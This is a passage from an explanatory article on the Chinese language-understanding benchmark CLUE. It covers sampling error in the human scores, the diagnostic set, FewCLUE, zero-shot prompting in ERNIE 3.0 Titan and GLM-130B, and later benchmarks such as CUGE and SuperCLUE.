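A sample of 100 items also leaves a lot of room for chance. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is:

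SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the human score is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100), or 3.9 percentage points, on AFQMC, 4.7 points on IFLYTEK and 3.7 on CSL. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so a different sample of questions could have raised or lowered the AFQMC score by about 7.7 points.

### Where the gap to humans comes from

The best model's average was 10.19 points below the human average. Xu and colleagues contrast this with GLUE and SuperGLUE, where models had already reached human level, and conclude that models had much room to improve in Chinese. The gap varies greatly by task, as the next table shows by comparing humans with RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large.

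| Task | Gap in points | Share of the total gap | 95% margin of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 23.68 | 25.8% | not calculated |
| CLUEWSC2020 | 16.62 | 18.1% | about 3 |
| CMRC 2018 | 15.82 | 17.3% | not calculated |
| TNEWS | 12.39 | 13.5% | 8.9 |
| OCNLI | 12.10 | 13.2% | 3.3 |
| AFQMC | 4.45 | 4.9% | 7.7 |
| IFLYTEK | 3.02 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| CSL | 1.87 | 2.0% | 7.2 |
| ChID | 1.73 | 1.9% | not calculated |

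C3, CLUEWSC2020 and CMRC 2018 account for about 61% of the gap between human and model scores. C3 is the clearest case of a task that was easy for people but hard for models. The difference on CLUEWSC2020 is also far too large to be due to chance, despite the small test set. Part of the gap on CMRC 2018 may come from the strict exact-match scoring, because RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large scored 77.95% on exact match but 92.11% on F1 in the repository's results.

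On AFQMC, IFLYTEK and CSL, the gap between the human and model scores is within the margin of error, so the data can't show whether people did better than the model. On TNEWS, both people and models did badly, but the gap of 12.39 points is larger than the margin of error.

The overall gap is more reliable than most of the gaps on individual tasks, because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. Based on the six human scores whose sample size is known, the human average has a margin of error of about 2 points. This leaves out any error in the other three scores, but a 10-point gap is very unlikely to be due to sampling.

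The preprint reports two human scores on IFLYTEK, 80% in its main results and 66% in its table of annotators, which adds to the uncertainty. The published paper gives 66% in both places, and FewCLUE also uses 66%. A score of 80% would widen the gap between humans and models on IFLYTEK from 3 points to 17, making it the second largest of the nine tasks.

The public leaderboard seems to have kept the higher human score for IFLYTEK. Its human average in November 2022 was 86.678, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent and Alibaba’s AI models understand Chinese better than humans*. That is about 1.6 points higher than the average in the paper. The published scores average exactly 86.678 if the IFLYTEK score is 80.3 instead of 66. The preprint's human average of 86.23 also fits 80.3, so the 80 in its table may be rounded.

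### The diagnostic set

Scores on the nine tasks don't show which features of Chinese a model handles badly. To test this, several linguists wrote 514 sentence pairs covering nine linguistic phenomena, in the same format as OCNLI. They wrote the pairs from scratch because GLUE's diagnostic items may be specific to English or to Western culture. The labels are fairly balanced, and always choosing the most common one would give 35.1% accuracy.

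The team fine-tuned three models on OCNLI and tested them on these pairs. The numbers below are accuracies in per cent.

| Phenomenon | Pairs | BERT-base | RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large | XLNet-mid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphora (what a pronoun refers to) | 48 | 47.9 | 58.3 | 47.9 |
| Argument structure (who does what to whom) | 50 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 54.0 |
| Common sense | 50 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 |
| Comparatives | 50 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 |
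| Double negation | 24 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Word meaning | 100 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| Monotonicity | 60 | 41.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Negation | 78 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| Time of event | 54 | 61.1 | 74.1 | 59.3 |
| All pairs | 514 | 53.5 | 61.5 | 54.7 |

All three models did much worse here than on OCNLI. RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, for example, fell from 78.20% to 61.5%. The linguists chose difficult phenomena, which explains some of the drop. Another likely reason is that OCNLI's hypotheses contain words that hint at the label, and such hints may not work on sentences by other writers.

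Monotonicity was the hardest category overall. It tests whether a statement stays true when a word in it becomes more general or more specific. For example, if some students like to sing in the shower room, it doesn't follow that some female students do. All three models got this example right, but none reached 45% on the category.

Some of the mistakes suggest that the models relied on similar wording. In one pair, the first sentence says that Xiaohong is sad and the second that she is ugly. The Chinese words for "sad" (*nánguò*) and "ugly" (*nánkàn*) share their first character, so the sentences differ by only one character. BERT-base and XLNet-mid both predicted that the first entails the second. In another pair, the first sentence says that Ma Li lives with her mother, Li Qin, and the second makes Ma Li the mother. All three models predicted entailment for this pair.

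The "time of event" category tests a feature particular to Chinese. Verbs don't change form to show tense, but small words after them can mark an action as ongoing (*zhe*), completed (*le*) or experienced at some time in the past (*guo*). In the preprint by Xu and colleagues, RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large scored 55.6% on this category after fine-tuning on CMNLI, the translated inference dataset, and 74.1% after training on OCNLI. Sentences written in Chinese may give a model better examples of these markers than sentences translated from English.

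But the same change of training data lowered its score on argument structure from 76% to 60%. Most categories have only about 50 pairs, so the changes amount to ten more correct answers on time of event and eight fewer on argument structure. A score of 60% on 50 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points, and with nine categories, one or two sizeable changes could well occur by chance. The scores are useful for finding sentences that a model gets wrong, but they are too imprecise to show that OCNLI is better training data than CMNLI for time of event, or worse for argument structure.

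## How researchers used CLUE and what followed it

In 2020 the best model was about ten points behind the human average. Chinese technology companies closed that gap within two years. By then, researchers had begun to test large models on the CLUE tasks without fine-tuning them, which changed what the scores measured.

The published paper by Xu and colleagues had 209 citations in the Scopus database by March 2026. The project's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub has about 4,200 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

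Papers introducing new models show more directly how developers used the tasks. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021), about a Baidu model with 260 billion parameters, reports results on all nine published tasks and on CMNLI. After fine-tuning, the model scored 87.59% on C3's test set, compared with 73.28% for the best 2020 baseline. On ChID's development set, it scored 92.58%, compared with 85.81% for RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large. But on IFLYTEK it beat the same RoBERTa model by less than a point (63.52% against 62.75%), despite being hundreds of times larger. This fits the suspicion that many of the remaining errors on IFLYTEK come from overlapping categories or wrong labels.

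### When models passed the human average

In November 2022 the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, reported that AI models had passed the human average on CLUE for the first time. Tencent's Hunyuan scored 86.918, Alibaba's AliceMind 86.685 and humans 86.678. Alibaba Cloud had announced its result a few days before these rankings, so AliceMind may have passed the human average first.

The newspaper gives only average scores, but its human average fits the human scores on the nine published tasks if the higher of the two IFLYTEK scores is used. The two models' averages therefore probably cover the same nine tasks.

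AliceMind beat the human average by only 0.007 points and Hunyuan by 0.24. One more correct answer among the 290 test items of CLUEWSC2020 raises a nine-task average by 0.038 points (100 / 290 / 9), so AliceMind's lead equals less than a fifth of one such answer and Hunyuan's about six. The human average has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the results support a tie at most.

The date is uncertain too, because another model may already have passed the published paper's lower human average of 85.09.

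A model can also match the human average while doing worse than humans on some tasks. It could, for example, offset errors on C3 by learning AFQMC's labelling conventions better than the human annotators did. The South China Morning Post also cited 2021 work by scientists at Auburn University and Adobe, who found that many models with better-than-human scores on certain comprehension tasks didn't detect when a sentence's words were in random order. This work came before the two record scores, so it isn't direct evidence about Hunyuan or AliceMind.

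Tencent announced in Tencent Tech's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Model Tops CLUE Leaderboard with Record Score* that Hunyuan had set another CLUE record, scoring 80.888 points. That score is from the separate classification leaderboard, so it can't be compared with the averages above.

### Learning from a few dozen examples

Fine-tuning usually takes thousands of labelled examples, which are expensive to produce. In July 2021 the CLUE team released FewCLUE, which tests how well models learn from far fewer. It keeps TNEWS, IFLYTEK, OCNLI, ChID, CSL and CLUEWSC2020 and replaces CLUE's other three tasks. In the new tasks, models judge whether product reviews are positive, sort scientific abstracts into 67 disciplines, and decide whether two short requests to a phone maker's voice assistant mean the same thing.

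Most FewCLUE tasks have only 32 to 240 training examples, so results depend heavily on which examples a model is trained on. The team therefore provides several training and development sets for each task. It also provides a public test set for research and a private one for the leaderboard. The public test set for CLUEWSC2020 has 976 items, more than three times as many as the test set in CLUE.

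The most successful methods turned the tasks into fill-in-the-blank exercises, like those used to pre-train models such as BERT. To classify a review of a phone case, for instance, the model reads the review followed by "I think it's ___ good". The review counts as positive if the model fills the blank with "very" and negative if it uses "not".

With ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa averaged 44.10 on the nine tasks. PET, which uses hand-written sentences like the one above, raised this to 57.44. P-tuning, which learns the added text as strings of numbers instead of words, reached 59.91. Humans averaged 82.50, and their lead was largest on CLUEWSC2020, where they scored 98% and no method reached 59%.

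Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 33.0% on OCNLI with 32 training examples, no better than guessing among three labels, and PET scored 44.0%. The EFL method, which first trained the model on the much larger CMNLI, reached 66.2%. Training on a related dataset evidently helped more than making better use of the 32 examples.

### Prompting without task training

In zero-shot testing, the model gets no training examples for the task. Researchers put each item into a short text, called a prompt, and compare the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. One prompt for inference in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* places "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. The word that gives the whole text the highest probability is taken as the model's answer.

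For a text x and a possible label y, the simplest rule is to choose the label with the highest probability P(y | x). This favours labels that are common words. Another rule corrects for this by dividing by the label's probability without the text:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y)

Suppose a headline raises the probability of "sports" from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of "agriculture" from 0.01 to 0.08. The simple rule chooses "sports", but the corrected rule chooses "agriculture", which scores 8 while "sports" scores 2.

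*ERNIE 3.0 Titan* uses different rules for different tasks, and the choice of rule can affect the scores. The results also come from development sets, so if the team compared prompts or rules on the same items, the scores will be somewhat too high.

Zero-shot scores can also come from an easier version of a task. On IFLYTEK, ERNIE 3.0 Titan scored 79.84% without fine-tuning but only 63.52% after it. The zero-shot test was probably easier, perhaps because the model chose from a few categories instead of all 119, since fine-tuning on 12,000 examples is unlikely to have lowered its score by 16 points. On FewCLUE's version of IFLYTEK, the model's zero-shot score was 40.42%.

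### GLM-130B and the inference tasks

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *GLM-130B*, introduced a 130-billion-parameter model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu.AI, trained on about as much Chinese as English. They compared it with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which is twice as large, on seven CLUE datasets and five FewCLUE datasets. The CLUE datasets included CMNLI and DRCD, which are not among the benchmark's nine published tasks.

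GLM-130B did better on all twelve, and by a wide margin on inference. The table also includes the 2020 scores of a fine-tuned BERT-base. The zero-shot scores are from development sets, so the comparison with BERT-base is approximate.

| Task | GLM-130B, zero-shot | ERNIE 3.0 Titan, zero-shot | BERT-base, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNLI | 77.0 | 51.7 | 79.69 |
| OCNLI | 74.7 | 44.6 | 72.20 |

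It would be easy to conclude that GLM-130B learned inference from raw text. But about 5% of its training material consisted of examples from 74 labelled datasets, written as instructions with answers. The team included no Chinese tasks, but many of the English ones are of the same types as CLUE's:

| Type of task | English datasets in GLM-130B's training | Chinese tasks of this type |
|---|---|---|
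| Inference | ANLI, CB, RTE | OCNLI, CMNLI |
| Matching sentences | MRPC, QQP, PAWS | AFQMC |
| Resolving pronouns | WSC, WinoGrande | CLUEWSC2020 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | SQuAD 2.0 and others | CMRC 2018 |
| Multiple-choice questions | RACE, DREAM and others | C3 |

The team even wrote the prompts for the Chinese items in English, adapting them from similar English tasks.

Zeng and colleagues discuss whether such a test still counts as zero-shot. For English, they rule out tasks with fixed labels, such as inference, if the model has trained on another dataset of that type. For Chinese, they allow every dataset, because the model must transfer what it learned to another language. They therefore exclude the English inference dataset MNLI but allow CMNLI, which is largely a translation of it.

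Zeng and colleagues report MNLI results in an appendix anyway, but acknowledge that GLM-130B's could be much better than the other models' because it had seen this type of task. GLM-130B scored 85.7%, while BLOOM-176B and OPT-175B, two models of similar size, scored about 36%. The same advantage probably explains much of GLM-130B's lead over ERNIE 3.0 Titan, whose paper describes no comparable training on inference. Baidu also measured ERNIE 3.0 Titan's scores before it had finished training the model, so they may understate the finished model's performance.

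The comparison is good evidence that a model can learn a task in English and then do it in Chinese, but weak evidence that GLM-130B had learned more about Chinese from raw text. To tell these two effects apart, researchers would have to test a version trained without the labelled English data.

The same problem affects the reading comprehension results. GLM-130B outperformed ERNIE 3.0 Titan by at least 260% on CMRC 2018 and DRCD, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that GLM-130B's fill-in-the-blank pre-training suits these tasks. But the model had also been trained on SQuAD 2.0 and similar English datasets, which is at least as plausible an explanation.

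The team also checked whether test data had leaked into the training text by looking for 13-token sequences that appeared in both. They found minimal overlap for CLUE, so the model is unlikely to have memorised many of the Chinese items. However, this check can miss reworded or translated copies, including the English originals of CMNLI.

GLM-130B's zero-shot score on OCNLI is in one respect more informative than the fine-tuned scores from 2020, because the model didn't train on OCNLI and so couldn't learn which words in that dataset's hypotheses reveal the label. It may still have learned more general clues from the English data.

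### CUGE's criticism of simple averages

*CUGE* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2021) criticises most existing benchmarks, citing CLUE among others, for collecting popular datasets without first deciding which abilities to test, and for reducing the results to a simple average. The CUGE benchmark starts from seven abilities, including text generation, conversation, translation and mathematical reasoning, and covers them with 21 datasets. It includes only one of CLUE's nine tasks, C3.

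The first criticism applies to CLUE, which tests no writing or conversation, although it was designed only to test understanding. The second applies less, because all nine CLUE scores are percentages of correct answers. CUGE also has to combine accuracy with measures such as BLEU, a translation score that is usually much lower.

CUGE puts its scores on one scale by dividing each by the score of a small baseline model, mT5-small, and multiplying by 100. For example, CPM-2, the best model in the paper, scored 86.1 on C3 and the baseline scored 41.5, so CPM-2's normalised score is 207. Yao and colleagues then average the normalised scores to get an overall index.

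The published results don't seem to follow this method. CPM-2's seven normalised scores average 194, but the paper gives its index as 157, which is the model's average raw score (51.2) as a percentage of the baseline's (32.5). The other two models' indexes fit the same calculation. The paper's overall ranking therefore seems to use the simple averaging that the paper criticises.

### SuperCLUE and general-purpose models

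By 2023, people were using language models as chatbots. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SuperCLUE*, argue that most benchmarks of CLUE's kind are unsuitable for such models, and that multiple-choice tests miss much of what users care about. SuperCLUE therefore combines users' votes on anonymous pairs of models, open questions, and multiple-choice versions of some of those questions. For the open questions, GPT-4 compares each model's answer with ChatGPT's. Six Chinese models scored within two points of each other on multiple choice (55.67% to 57.67%), but their rates of winning or tying against ChatGPT on the open questions ranged from 22% to 50%. This may be partly because the multiple-choice set has only about 300 questions, too few to separate models that are close together. GPT-4's judgments also sometimes differed from users' votes. For example, GPT-4 ranked RWKV-world-7B last of the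 eleven models, but users rated it above two others.

The team's own work has since moved in this direction. Apart from CLUE itself, every project featured on the CLUE benchmark organisation's GitHub page belongs to SuperCLUE, which includes separate tests for safety, AI agents, cars and answering questions from retrieved documents.

### Recent scores on CLUEWSC2020

Developers have continued to use individual CLUE datasets. LLM Stats' *CLUEWSC*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists three general-purpose models from late 2024 and 2025. Kimi-k1.5 scored 91.4%, DeepSeek-V3 90.9% and ERNIE 4.5 48.6%. The best 2020 baseline scored 81.38%, and humans scored 98%.

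The half-point gap between Kimi-k1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 equals one or two answers on a set of about 300 items, so it does not show which is better. ERNIE 4.5 scored below the 50% expected from random guessing and well below the estimated 63% from always choosing the most common answer. This is more likely due to a problem with the prompt or with how the evaluators read the model's answers than to an inability to resolve pronouns, especially since the much older ERNIE 3.0 Titan scored 81.08% on the development set without task training.
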